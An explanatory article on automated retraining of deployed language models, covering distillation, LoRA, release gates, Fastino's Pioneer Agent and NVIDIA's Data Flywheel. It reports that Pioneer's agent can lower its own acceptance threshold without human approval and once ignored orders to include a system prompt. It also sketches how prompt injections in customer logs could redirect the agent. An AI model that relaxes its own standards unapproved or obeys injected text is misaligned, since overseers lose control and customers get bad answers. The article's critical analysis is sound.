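# Automated retraining of deployed AI models on data written by another model

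## How an automated retraining loop works

In automated retraining, software updates a machine-learning model that is already in use. The software collects the model's mistakes, prepares new training examples, trains a new version and deploys it, then repeats the cycle. In recent systems, a large language model does much of the work that engineers used to do, sorting the mistakes and writing examples meant to correct them. Engineers call this model the teacher and the model that trains on its examples the student. A fleet is a group of students that a company updates from the same teacher or pipeline.

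A bank might use a small language model to sort the questions customers type into its app. The model assigns each message to one of several dozen categories, such as "card lost" or "refund not arrived", and the app passes the message to the matching team. A large general model could do this job, but Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pioneer Agent* that such models are often too expensive to run at scale and slower to answer. In some industries, the data also cannot leave the organisation, according to Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues in *Machine Learning Without Data*. They work for Distil Labs, a company that builds small "student" models with help from a larger "teacher" model. In one test on Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' requests, their student had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside a model) and sorted 89.5% of the requests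 correctly, compared with 91% for the 70-billion-parameter teacher. The same student reached 76% when it trained only on a handful of real examples.

### From the log to the training set

The loop starts from the production log, the stored record of real requests and the model's answers. The log also needs a verdict on whether the model chose the right category for each message and, if it didn't, a correction. A clerk who moves a misdirected message to another team supplies both. If no clerk does this, the bank can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or corrects another model's outputs.

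Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning in production, lists five triggers for retraining: a person's command, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a fall in measured performance, and a marked change in the incoming data. The last needs no verdicts, because the bank can detect that customers have begun writing about a new product without knowing how their messages should be sorted. *AgentTune* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for training AI agents that can also start retraining when its store of failures reaches a set size, when one type of failure dominates the store, or when a previously unseen type keeps recurring. The software first checks that no other retraining is under way and that the store does not consist mostly of bad examples.

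*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule, a trigger that watches the error rate, and a statistical detector of change in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, as the bank's does, the schedule won after both sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings responding to noise before any real change arrived, and the detector missed slow changes. Both did better than the schedule only when old patterns kept returning. Dasari used small linear classifiers and supplied the correct labels immediately, so the size of these gaps probably does not carry over to language models whose labels arrive late and may be wrong. A fixed schedule may also not be the best option, since *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent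 for model retraining* (2026) reports better results from a learned policy that decides at each moment whether to fine-tune or wait. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes the underlying trade-off as the cost of retraining against the cost of a stale model's mistakes. The stale model also keeps answering customers while its replacement trains.

The next step is to diagnose each failure. Suppose the log contains 200. In 120 of them, the student filed "refund not arrived" messages under "refund request"; in 50, the message concerned a product that has no category; and in the other 30, the student was right and the judge was wrong. Only the first group requires new training examples. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use a language model to assign each failure one of five causes, including a wrong tool and a made-up output. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a method in which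 each diagnosis identifies the concept the student lacks, explains the failure and recommends a repair. The method sets the number of new examples for each subject according to that subject's share of the errors.

The teacher now writes new messages similar to the 120 about refunds ("Two weeks and my money still isn't back") and labels each with its category. Golebiowski and colleagues generate about 10,000 examples per task from 10 to 50 real ones. Engineers often mix in replay data, old training examples that help the student keep what it could already do. Without them, a model that trains on refund messages may get worse at handling messages about lost cards, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

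Filters then remove bad examples. Golebiowski and colleagues use simple rules that discard texts of unusual length, texts that begin with stray punctuation, near-copies of accepted examples, texts that resemble no accepted example, and structured outputs that break the required format. They credit this step with removing the teacher's mistakes, which seems too generous. The rules test form, and a fluent message of normal length with the wrong category passes all of them, so the bank still depends on its teacher for correct labels.

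### Training the student

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted set of examples. A language model works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let $x$ be the customer's message and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the answer that the teacher wrote. A student that imitates written outputs minimises

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

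where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token after the message and the earlier tokens. If the category is a single token and the student gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0; at 0.6 it is about 0.5. Training shifts the weights so that the loss falls.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues multiply each term in the loss by a weight of 1 for the agent's own prose, 2 for its tool calls, and 0 for outside text. Tool calls get more weight because a malformed call does more harm than clumsy wording. Their format treats a human correction in the log as outside text, so the student can read it as context, but this loss does not train the student to reproduce it.

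Distillation is the general name for training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the teacher's probabilities and not just its final answer. For one refund message the teacher might give 0.70 to "refund not arrived", 0.25 to "refund request" and 0.05 to "card lost". A written label keeps only the winner. The full set of probabilities also carries the information that the message lies near a border between two categories, a point that *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes about images. Because trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer, the method first flattens the distribution. If $s_k$ is the teacher's raw score for category $k$,

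$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

with a "temperature" $\tau$ above 1. At $\tau = 2$ the three probabilities in the example become about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The student, whose own scores pass through the same formula, minimises a weighted average of two losses:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = (1-\lambda)\,H(y, p^{s}) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,H(\tilde p^{\,t}, \tilde p^{\,s}), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k.$$

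Here $y$ is the correct label, $p^{s}$ is the student's ordinary distribution, $\tilde p^{\,t}$ and $\tilde p^{\,s}$ are the flattened distributions of the teacher and student, and $\lambda$ is the share of the loss assigned to imitation. Flattening scales the training signal by about $1/\tau^2$, and the factor $\tau^2$ offsets this. For longer texts, *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) gives the corresponding loss token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

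A firm whose teacher returns only text has to use $L_{\text{text}}$. Golebiowski and colleagues do so too, and still speak of distillation.

Either loss can change all of the student's weights or only a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the addition, now common under the name of LoRA adapter. Take a layer of the network that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $\theta_0$. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), the layer with its adapter computes

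$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_0$ stays fixed and training changes only the thin matrices $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. If $\theta_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights; an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) holds 131,072, less than 1% of that. Since $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, the student begins training with exactly its old behaviour. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by up to 10,000 times and the memory needed by a factor of three. Cheap updates of this sort make frequent retraining of a whole fleet affordable.

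### Release, monitoring and rollback

The new version is a candidate until it passes a test called a release gate, and only then does it replace the version in use. Google Cloud recommends that the candidate beat the current model on a test set and perform evenly across segments of the data. The bank would therefore score each category separately, since the average can improve even when accuracy on "card lost" falls sharply. A regression set of messages that the old version sorted correctly shows such losses directly.

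Lyngkhoi and colleagues rebuild their test set from an agent's past successful runs and add a separate check that its step-by-step behavior has not worsened. They ran the full loop once. Accuracy rose from 0.33 to 1.00, or from two of six test cases to all six, but the behavior check did not run. This trial shows that the parts work together, but it is far too small to show that the loop would stop a bad update.

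Once a candidate passes, a careful operator introduces it gradually. In a shadow deployment, the candidate sorts real messages while the operator still uses the old version's answers. In a canary release, it serves a small share of customers before the rest. Monitoring then adds its answers and the verdicts on them to the log, where the next cycle begins. If the metrics worsen, the operator rolls back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), dataset or configuration. Google Cloud's design keeps a pointer to the previous model for this purpose. Restoring only the weights may not fix the problem for long, because the next cycle will train on any faulty examples still in the dataset. Atreja and colleagues therefore start every retraining from the original base model, so that restoring an earlier dataset also restores the earlier behaviour.

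### LLM2LLM and training on errors

The middle steps of this loop predate the production systems built around them. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a student model, Llama-2-7B, on a small set of examples with known answers, then tested it on the same examples. For each example the student still got wrong, a teacher model, GPT-3.5, wrote a new one on the same concept with different content. The researchers added the new examples to the set and retrained the student, repeating the process for ten rounds.

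Ordinary fine-tuning on 74 school mathematics problems gave 0.99% accuracy on separate test questions. The loop raised this to 19.56% by adding 391 new examples. With all 7,473 available problems, the gain was much smaller, from 36.01% to 41.24%. On TREC, a question-sorting task similar to the bank's, 60 starting examples gave 26.2% and the loop raised this to 78.8%, but adding a similar number of real examples instead of synthetic ones gave 89.2%. Synthetic data was thus a good substitute when real data was scarce, but not always an equal one. Restarting from the base model each round also improved accuracy. In a mathematics test with 100 starting problems, restarting gave 23.75%, compared with 14.71% when training continued from the last version.

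These results depend on an answer key, which the bank lacks. Lee and colleagues used theirs to identify wrong answers and to give the teacher the correct answer along with each question. A production log has no key unless someone supplies one. Muller, Le and colleagues built the same type of loop in *Dynamic Knowledge Elicitation* for questions about the Python programming language. GPT-4o mini wrote the question-and-answer pairs from Python's documentation, marked the student's errors, wrote and answered ten follow-up questions for each error, and graded the final student. If GPT-4o mini gets something wrong about Python, the student can learn the mistake and still score well.

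### Fixed-teacher and self-feeding loops

In a fixed-teacher loop, the student's outputs serve only to show where it fails, and it trains on answers from a teacher whose weights do not change. In a self-feeding loop, a model's outputs become training data for itself or its successor. Lee and colleagues distinguish their method, which uses a fixed teacher, from earlier work that fine-tuned a model on its own filtered outputs.

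Real systems can blur the line between training a model on its own output and training it on another model's. In on-policy distillation, which *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The student's text determines which situations it learns from, and the teacher's scores determine how it is corrected. A bank that adds every message that drew no complaint to its "correct" examples trains the student on its own answers, even if the bank also pays for a teacher. The test set of Lyngkhoi and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because a gate built from an agent's past successes provides little information about tasks the agent has always failed.

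When Lee and colleagues let their teacher model write new examples from its own earlier examples as well as from the original problems, the number of added examples grew from 471 to 4,302, but accuracy fell from 23.75% to 18.32%. Some of the teacher's examples contained logical errors, and the researchers suspected that further rounds would spread them.

### Where a person can stand

People can review this loop at four points. Someone can read the new examples before training and could notice refund messages labeled with the wrong category. Someone can also review the training plan, deciding which failures to repair and how much replay data to use, and could see that messages about a new product need a new category rather than more training. Before release, someone can inspect the candidate model and its test results. After release, someone can monitor the model and order a rollback, but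 by then some customers will have already received bad answers.

At the first three of these places, a person's involvement counts as review only if they can stop the update. The pipeline in Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* retrains a model, registers and evaluates it, and sends an email. This step counts as review only if the release waits for a reply. Lyngkhoi and colleagues offer a stage for their decision workflows that waits for a decision and, if none arrives in time, follows the path for a failed or denied request. They do not describe a similar pause after a retrained adapter passes the gate and before it is deployed.

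An update ships without human review when nobody with the power to stop it checks the data, the training plan or the release. A person may still monitor the running model. If nobody does, the loop runs unattended, and a bad update stays in service until software detects it or a customer complains. People still chose the teacher model, the thresholds and the test set, but they did so before the update existed.

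## Pioneer Agent: a model that diagnoses and retrains small models

Pioneer Agent automates most of the retraining loop for small language models. Fastino Labs, a company that trains and hosts such models for other businesses, published a paper about it in April 2026 and sells the service under the name Pioneer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large general model from Anthropic, searches the log of a deployed model's mistakes, assembles a training set, starts the training and tests the result. The models it retrains are much smaller. Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, which write text, have about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GLiNER2, which sorts texts or marks the names in them, has 205 million, according to Pioneer's launch post.

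The agent (Sonnet and its tools) can build a student from only a written description of a task, which is called cold-start mode. Atreja and colleagues at Fastino treat production mode, in which the agent repairs a student already in use, as their main contribution.

### From judged failures to a training set

In production mode, each log entry has a verdict, a corrected answer and the judge's reasons. The judge can be a language model or a simple rule, such as a comparison with a known label. If a person has also judged the entry, their verdict overrides the automatic one. The agent rarely reads more than about 50 entries itself, even from a log of tens of thousands, so its diagnosis relies on counts and on summaries from another copy of Sonnet.

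The agent sorts the failures into clusters and marks each cluster as fixable by training or as external. In the bank's log, it would mark the misfiled refund messages as fixable and the messages about a new product as external.

Before writing training data, the agent tests the deployed model for suspected weaknesses. If the model seems to confuse "refund not arrived" with "refund request", the agent writes new messages close to the border between the two and sends them to the model. If long messages seem to cause the trouble, the agent takes short messages that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until it gets them wrong. A weakness that doesn't reappear was probably an accident of the sample. The agent adds the test messages that produce errors to the training set.

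Corrected failures make up 40–60% of that set, replay data 10–20%, and hard negatives the remaining 25–35%. A hard negative closely resembles another example but has a different correct answer. For example, "Can I get a refund?" is a hard negative for "When will I get my refund?". For each difficult case, the agent writes one corrected example and one hard negative, so that the student learns both what belongs in a category and what falls outside it. No category may have more than three times as many examples as any other, and the examples must match the failing requests in length. For writing tasks, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1 can add step-by-step reasoning to the answers. These rules control the balance and variety of the data, but they would not reveal a wrong correction from the judge or a hidden trait that a student picks up from a teacher's harmless-looking text.

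### Restarting from the base model

The agent trains every new version from the original base model. Suppose the bank instead trained each version from the last, and an engineer found faulty refund examples in the second of five datasets. Deleting them would not remove their effect, because every later version inherited weights shaped by those examples. When every version starts from the base model, the engineer can delete the examples and retrain. Any remaining fault must come from the current dataset, the training settings or the base model, which narrows the search. Starting from the base model may also improve accuracy, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

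Loading a saved checkpoint restores a model's old behavior exactly, while retraining on the old dataset restores it only approximately, because two training runs on the same data can differ. An operator who needs to stop bad answers quickly should therefore load the checkpoint first and then use the dataset to find the cause.

The small share of replay data is also poorly suited to a restart. Atreja and colleagues describe this share in one passage as 10–20% of the new training set and in another as 10–20% of the previous one. If the bank trained its current student on 1,000 examples, it would replay 100 to 200 of them under the second description. If training continued from the current student, its weights would still hold what it learned from the other 800 or more, though this might fade. A restart discards those weights, so the new student learns nothing from the examples left out. In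 Atreja and colleagues' benchmark, the agent avoids this problem by training on all the data it has selected so far. They do not compare the two approaches.

### The acceptance rule

The agent tests each candidate on two sets of logged requests. The evaluation set contains every failure in the log. The regression set, drawn from the old version's correct answers, is between 30% and 100% as large as the evaluation set and spread across the categories. A candidate passes if

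$$a \ge 0.96 \quad \text{and} \quad r \le 2,$$

where $a$ is its score on the evaluation set and $r$ is the number of requests in the regression set that it now gets wrong. With 453 failures in the log, it must repair at least 435 and break no more than two of the sampled requests. Atreja and colleagues chose a count because a percentage would allow more broken answers as the set grows. How strict the count is still depends on the sample (two in 50 is 4%, two in 500 is 0.4%), and a sample of this size can miss harm altogether. Their text is also inconsistent about the borderline case. The formula accepts two regressions, while the description of the training loop rejects them.

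A candidate that reaches the threshold must then pass the evaluation set from the previous checkpoint, again with at most two regressions. If the bank repaired refund messages in March and card messages in April, the April candidate must still handle the March failures. Atreja and colleagues say this check and the replay data together ensure that performance never declines from one release to the next, but the rule doesn't guarantee this, because each release may break up to two requests in each set and the May check covers only the April set. By then the March repairs depend on the replay data and whatever the regression sample includes. The paper reports no case in which this second check stopped a candidate.

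The threshold of 0.96 is a default, and the agent may lower it after concluding that training cannot fix the remaining failures, for instance because they are hostile inputs or the log has the wrong labels. Some flexibility makes sense, since a rigid threshold could force the agent to keep training on mistakes in the log. But this lets the model that built the training set also decide whether the result has to meet the standard. Atreja and colleagues set no limit on how far the agent can lower the threshold and do not require a person to approve the change.

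Their test on CoNLL-2003, a public collection of news sentences with marked names, shows what a lower standard can look like. GLiNER2 had marked 11,367 names that weren't there and missed 1,890. Its F1, which combines these two kinds of error and equals 1 for a perfect result, was 0.345. The agent added many sentences without names to the training data, switched to a larger version of GLiNER2 and raised the confidence required to mark a name from the usual 0.5 to 0.99. The number of failing requests fell from 2,740 to 821, and F1 rose to 0.810, which is still far below 0.96. The paper gives no regression count for this test. The larger model may also be slower and cost more to run, and neither part of the acceptance rule measures speed or cost.

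The agent can also run a test incorrectly. In one run, it left out a system prompt (fixed instructions that come before each request) despite explicit orders to include it, and accuracy dropped to 11%. An engineer would probably notice such a large drop, but an error that raised the score would look like a successful repair.

### The CLINC150 repair

The most detailed production case uses CLINC150, a public collection of short requests to a digital assistant, each labeled with what the user wants. Fastino sent 2,999 of these requests, covering 30 labels, through GLiNER2 on its own platform. GLiNER2 chose the right label for 2,546 of them, or 84.9%, and failed on the other 453. No customers took part in the case, which Fastino calls "production-style". The dataset's own labels showed which answers were wrong, so the test skipped the work of finding them, one of the bank's hardest problems.

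The agent found that a few confusions explained many of the failures. GLiNER2 had labeled 39 of the 40 failing requests about flight status as questions about the time, apparently because they began with "how long". It had labeled 23 of the 26 failing requests about rolling over a 401(k), an American retirement account, as ordinary transfers. Requests to change a user name accounted for the most failures, 58, and GLiNER2 had classified 39 of these as questions about what the assistant could do.

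The agent wrote a training set of 1,254 examples and trained two candidates on it, one by adding a LoRA adapter and one by updating all the weights. It chose the second, which fixed 450 of the 453 failures but got one of 198 previously correct requests wrong. The old student was a base model that had never been fine-tuned, so the agent had no earlier training data to replay.

Atreja and colleagues summarize the result as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures have different denominators. The old version labeled 84.9% of all 2,999 requests correctly. The new version correctly labeled 99.3% of the 453 requests that the old version got wrong. The mismatch matters little, because the new version would label about 99.5% of the whole log correctly if the 198 requests are representative.

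The overlap between training and testing is more serious. Under production mode's rules, the evaluation set contains all the failures in the log, and the training set includes failures from the same log with the right answers attached. Atreja and colleagues write that the 1,254 examples included corrected failures, and they do not mention keeping any failures out of training. The agent therefore probably tested the student on requests it had been trained on. If so, the 99.3% would show that GLiNER2 could learn the corrections while keeping nearly all of the sampled older behavior, but not how it handles new requests, such as the next customer asking how long a replacement card takes. The paper reports no test on new requests. Pioneer's launch post nevertheless presents the figure as "99.3% accuracy on intent classification", which most readers would take to mean accuracy on new requests.

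Of the three failures that remained, one was a mistake in the dataset, which labeled "tell me about today weather" as a question about a replacement card. The agent recognized the mistake and left it alone. It examined this entry because the student had failed to learn the label. Any mislabeled entries the student did learn would count among the 450 repairs.

The agent then wrote 17 more examples for the other two failures and retrained. The score fell to 98.5%, about four more failures than before, so the agent went back to the earlier version. The rejected version was still well above the 0.96 threshold and might have passed if the agent had produced it first. Atreja and colleagues credit the rollback to a rule against adding data once accuracy exceeds 99%, but their stated policy contains no such rule. Above 95%, the policy is to add two or three examples for each remaining type of failure.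 They suggest that the new examples interfered with what the student had learned. With one run of each version, a difference of four requests could also be chance, but keeping the earlier version was sensible either way.

The repair took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48, of which $1.98 went to Sonnet and $1.50 to training and computing. The estimate excludes verdicts, which came free with the dataset. Two longer runs on school mathematics cost $25.62 and $32.98. Atreja and colleagues compare these sums with an engineer's pay of $150 an hour. At that rate, an engineer who spent ten seconds reading each of the 1,254 training examples would take about three and a half hours and cost roughly $520. That is about 150 times the cost of the repair, so a company that updates many students this way has a strong reason not to read the data.

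### Corrupted and hostile log entries

CLINC150 provided a clean log, but real logs contain text from strangers, some of which is bad training material. Atreja and colleagues distinguish fixable noise from poison. A request with a typo, a missing ending or a chatty opening is fixable if its original answer is still correct, and training on it may teach the student to handle untidy messages. An entry is poison if training on it unchanged would teach the wrong behavior. In one example, a corrupted math problem says someone "didn't buy" an item, but the recorded answer assumes they did. A student trained on this pair learns to ignore "didn't". Poison also includes gibberish, questions on unrelated subjects, and prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a text to make a model disobey its operator.

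The agent discards the poison and builds contrasting pairs of examples from the fixable entries. Simple rules about form would miss "didn't buy", because a filter can detect the problem only by comparing the question with its answer. The agent seems well suited to making that comparison. Atreja and colleagues list the types of corruption it excluded on a mathematics test, but they do not report how often it kept poison or discarded good entries.

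The paper also leaves some doubt about whether the agent had to detect the poison by itself. It says that the agent judges each failure in production, but in the benchmark, the type of corruption is already available from the software that corrupted the questions. The paper's sample database query groups failures by a log field that records this type. If the agent could read that field during the benchmark, part of its success came from labels that no real log would have.

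Hostile entries in the log could affect the agent as well as the student. Sonnet reads samples from the log and can run any command inside an isolated container. A customer could write a message telling the agent to drop a category from the regression set or to treat certain failures as external. Atreja and colleagues treat prompt injections only as bad training examples and do not test whether one could redirect the agent.

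### AdaptFT-Bench and the 43-point claim

Atreja and colleagues built AdaptFT-Bench to test the whole loop as poisoned data accumulates. They took questions from public test collections, corrupted many of them and recorded a student's answers to create an artificial log. The default settings add typos to 10% of the questions, false premises to 3% and prompt injections to 2%. A question can have more than one of these faults. The seven scenarios cover school mathematics (GSM8K, with two different students), science questions (ARC-Challenge), trivia (TriviaQA), short Python programs (HumanEval), and summaries of news articles (XSum) and conversations (SAMSum).

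Each scenario has three stages of about 500 log entries, with poison rates of 15%, 25% and 40%. In each stage, 70% of the entries are available for training. The rest go into a single test set that covers all three stages. The agent may train the model up to twice per stage and keeps the previous version if the new one is worse.

The paper compares the agent with a "naive" pipeline that trains once per stage on everything in the log and always deploys the result. This resembles a company that pays for some human labeling but doesn't check it. Clean entries always have correct labels. About 30% of noisy failures have no correction, so the naive pipeline trains the student on its own wrong answers. Among poisoned entries, about half have a wrong correction and about a fifth have a correct one.

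For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the accuracy of the two pipelines was:

| Stage | Poison rate | Naive pipeline | Pioneer Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 4.3 |
| Stage 1 | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% | 15.0 |
| Stage 2 | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% | 15.8 |
| Stage 3 | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |

The naive pipeline lost nine points when the first corrupted entries arrived, then regained about two although the share of corrupted entries kept rising. In this scenario, training on unfiltered logs clearly did harm, but the harm did not increase with that share.

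On TriviaQA, the final gap between the agent and the naive pipeline was 43 points, as Pioneer's launch post correctly reports. In their abstract, Atreja and colleagues instead write that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", and a later company post about the research behind Pioneer repeats the claim. The paper's results show no such fall. The next table gives the scores before any corrupted entries arrived and at the end. The figures are percentages except for XSum and SAMSum, where they measure how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary.

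| Scenario | Naive, clean data | Naive, final | Agent, clean data | Agent, best | Gap on clean data | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 71.6 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2-3B | 19.8 | 14.5 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.9 | 55.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 34.0 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 14.6 | 17.8 |
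| XSum | 10.9 | 6.5 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| SAMSum | 21.7 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

The naive pipeline's score fell by 0.9 points on TriviaQA and rose by 2.9 on ARC-Challenge. On TriviaQA, 39.5 points of the 43-point gap between the pipelines existed before either had seen a corrupted entry, so filtering out poison or rolling back bad updates cannot have caused that part of the gap. Atreja and colleagues attribute the much smaller initial gap on GSM8K to better selection of clean data, but they do not explain why the same advantage should be so large on TriviaQA.

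The TriviaQA scores are puzzling for another reason. In the separate cold-start test, the agent could raise the same student model to only 48.6% and attributed 89% of the remaining failures to missing knowledge. In the benchmark, the student scored 73.5% after training on clean data alone, even though the test set included corrupted questions. Atreja and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly because the two test sets differ. But corrupted questions should be harder, so the 25-point difference needs an explanation. Without one, TriviaQA is weak evidence for the agent, and the mathematics scenarios are more informative.

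Even there, the comparison favors the agent, because the naive pipeline has no rollback. If it had kept its first version on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, it would have stayed at 71.6%, and the final gap would have been 9.6 points instead of 16.5. The agent's scores cannot fall, because the system keeps the previous version whenever a new one does worse, as Atreja and colleagues acknowledge. This is guaranteed only if the agent chooses its versions with the same test questions that produce the published scores. In that case, the published scores are slightly inflated, since some versions will have been chosen because of lucky results. That effect is probably far too small to explain a 9.6-point gap.

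Another experiment comes closer to isolating the value of the filter. Using GSM8K and Qwen3-8B, Atreja and colleagues gave every training example a correct answer, including the poisoned ones, and tested the student on 572 questions. It scored 56.6% untrained and 64.4% after naive retraining. Training only on clean benchmark data gave 71.2% and the agent's filtered data 72.2%, a difference of about six questions, which could easily be chance. The agent's small lead came entirely from the clean questions. On the noisy ones, the student trained on clean data did slightly better, at 62.6% against 61.7%, which weighs against the paper's suggestion that selected noisy examples made the student more robust than clean data could. A bank with enough trustworthy examples might therefore do about as well by leaving noisy entries out of training.

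Fastino built the agent, the benchmark and the naive pipeline. It has released the software that corrupts the questions, so other researchers can create similar logs, but it has kept the full records of the agent's runs private. Atreja and colleagues list relying on a single platform as a limitation and leave open whether the results apply to other companies' logs.

### Approval before deployment

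Atreja and colleagues call a model that meets the acceptance rule "the new deployment candidate", but they don't say who or what releases it to customers. All the conditions they describe are automatic tests. They mention no person who reads the training data or approves the release, and they don't state that the system works without human review.

People do have a place earlier in the loop, as a source of verdicts. Reviewers tend to skip answers in which the student is confident, so a confident mistake can escape them. The platform therefore adjusts the student's confidence $c$ with its past accuracy $h$ on the same label:

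$$c' = w\,h + (1-w)\,c.$$

If the student is 95% confident that a message belongs under "refund request" but has been right about that label only 60% of the time, a weight $w$ of 0.5 lowers the confidence to 77.5%, which makes a reviewer more likely to look at the message. When someone corrects an answer, the platform applies the correction to similar unlabeled messages, judging similarity by the words they share. This saves work, but it can spread a reviewer's mistake to other messages. It can also produce wrong labels in cases like CLINC150, where requests with similar wording belonged under different labels.

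Fastino's public pages conflict on whether customers control the release of retrained models. Pioneer's launch post says that deployed models improve "without any human intervention". An early version of the user guide, Pioneer's *Adaptive Inference*, says the platform automatically promotes a new checkpoint that scores better than the old one. A later version says customers control promotion and should review the results before deploying a checkpoint, although its opening summary still describes promotion as automatic. The documentation's overview page, Pioneer's *Drop us in. We'll ship the models*, contains both accounts, one under "You control routing" and the other in a passage on checkpoints that need no redeployment. In *FAQ*, Vish S writes that the improvement loop "runs on its own" and that tests come before any change in traffic, but does not mention a person's approval. Customers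 who want human review would have to find out which account applies to their deployment. If the later guide is accurate, they can stop an update at release but have to judge it mainly by the scores the platform supplies.

Atreja and colleagues also use the word "rollback" more narrowly than is usual in operations. In every rollback they report, the agent discarded a candidate during testing, before it had answered any customer. They describe no shadow deployment, canary release or monitoring that would restore an old version after a bad update had reached users. According to the overview page, though, each run comes with a report on the training data, test results, rollout stages and checkpoint history, which would help an engineer trace a fault afterwards. A promoted checkpoint keeps the same address and model name as the old one, so the bank's app would begin using it without any change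 to the app's code.

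## NVIDIA's Data Flywheel and Sherlock: automation with a person at one step

Pioneer Agent retrains a small model to correct its mistakes. In 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA released open-source software for a loop that instead aims to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. *Data Flywheel Foundational Blueprint* (2025), the guide in the software's public repository, explains how it works. "Data flywheel" is an industry term for a loop in which data from a running product improves the product.

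Suppose the bank had used a 70-billion-parameter model to sort its messages from the start. The software would train smaller student models on the large model's past answers and look for one that could replace it. The large model would be both the deployed model and the teacher.

### How the blueprint tests smaller models

The application records every request and answer, along with a label for the task. One large model may chat with customers, rewrite search queries and choose tools, while a small model may manage only one of these jobs, so the software uses the labels to handle each task separately. For each task, it removes duplicate entries and divides the rest into training and test sets. No person supplies correct answers, so both sets treat the large model's answers as correct. NVIDIA acknowledges that doing this, and training on users' messages without first removing personal details,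 "may go against common wisdom".

The software tests each candidate in three ways:

- as it is, on the original requests;
- with a few examples from the log added to the prompt;
- with a LoRA adapter trained on the log.

An LLM judge rates how similar the candidate's answers are to the large model's on a scale from 0 to 1. The example settings in NVIDIA's technical post on the blueprint reserve only 20 log entries for this evaluation. A candidate that disagrees with the large model on one request in ten would still match it on all 20 about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). A company should raise the number before relying on the score.

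NVIDIA tried the software on a customer-support agent that answers product questions, tracks orders and handles returns. The customers' questions were synthetic. After training, Llama-3.2-1B reached 98% of the tool-calling accuracy of the agent's original model, Llama-3.3-70B, and needed one graphics processor instead of two.

The guide also describes an internal chatbot for personnel questions, where a 1-billion-parameter model again reached about 98% of the large model's accuracy at choosing tools. NVIDIA says this saves up to 98.6% of running costs but does not explain the calculation. The figure may simply reflect the difference in size, since 1 billion parameters is 98.6% fewer than 70 billion. The large model has four jobs in that chatbot, and NVIDIA names only tool choice as simple enough for the small model.

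### Who promotes the new model

The guide advises users to think of the flywheel "as a flashlight, not an autopilot" and says that promotion to production remains a human decision. But when NVIDIA announced the software, it promised to "automatically trigger retraining and redeployment pipelines". The guide itself opens by describing an autonomous service that continuously discovers and promotes more efficient models.

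Other NVIDIA pages don't make clear whether a person promotes the candidate. The technical post says that developers and administrators can promote it "programmatically", which could mean that a person enters a command or that a script does it overnight. NVIDIA's download page lists promotion among the stages that the workflow software runs. The product page *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels*, updated in April 2026, calls the operation "semi-autonomous" and says that it needs no human curation of the data.

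In the guide, which gives the most detailed instructions, the loop ends with scores and files that an engineer can download and inspect. The user therefore seems to make the final decision, but could automate it. NVIDIA had marked the blueprint as deprecated by September 2026, but companies can keep running their copies because the software is open source.

### Errors that the teacher and student share

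An engineer who follows NVIDIA's advice has to decide mainly from similarity scores. For a sorting task, similarity is the share $s$ of messages on which the student and teacher choose the same category. If their accuracies are $a_S$ and $a_T$, then

$$|a_S - a_T| \le 1 - s,$$

because their accuracies can differ only through messages on which they disagree. If the teacher is right about 96% of messages and the student agrees with it on 98%, the student's accuracy lies somewhere between 94% and 98%. The score alone can't narrow this range, and it gives no information about the teacher's own accuracy.

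Because the software ranks students by their similarity to the teacher, it can favor a less accurate one. Suppose the teacher gets 40 of 1,000 messages wrong. A student that copies every answer has a similarity of 100% and an accuracy of 96%. Another student corrects 20 of the mistakes and copies everything else, so its similarity and accuracy are both 98%.

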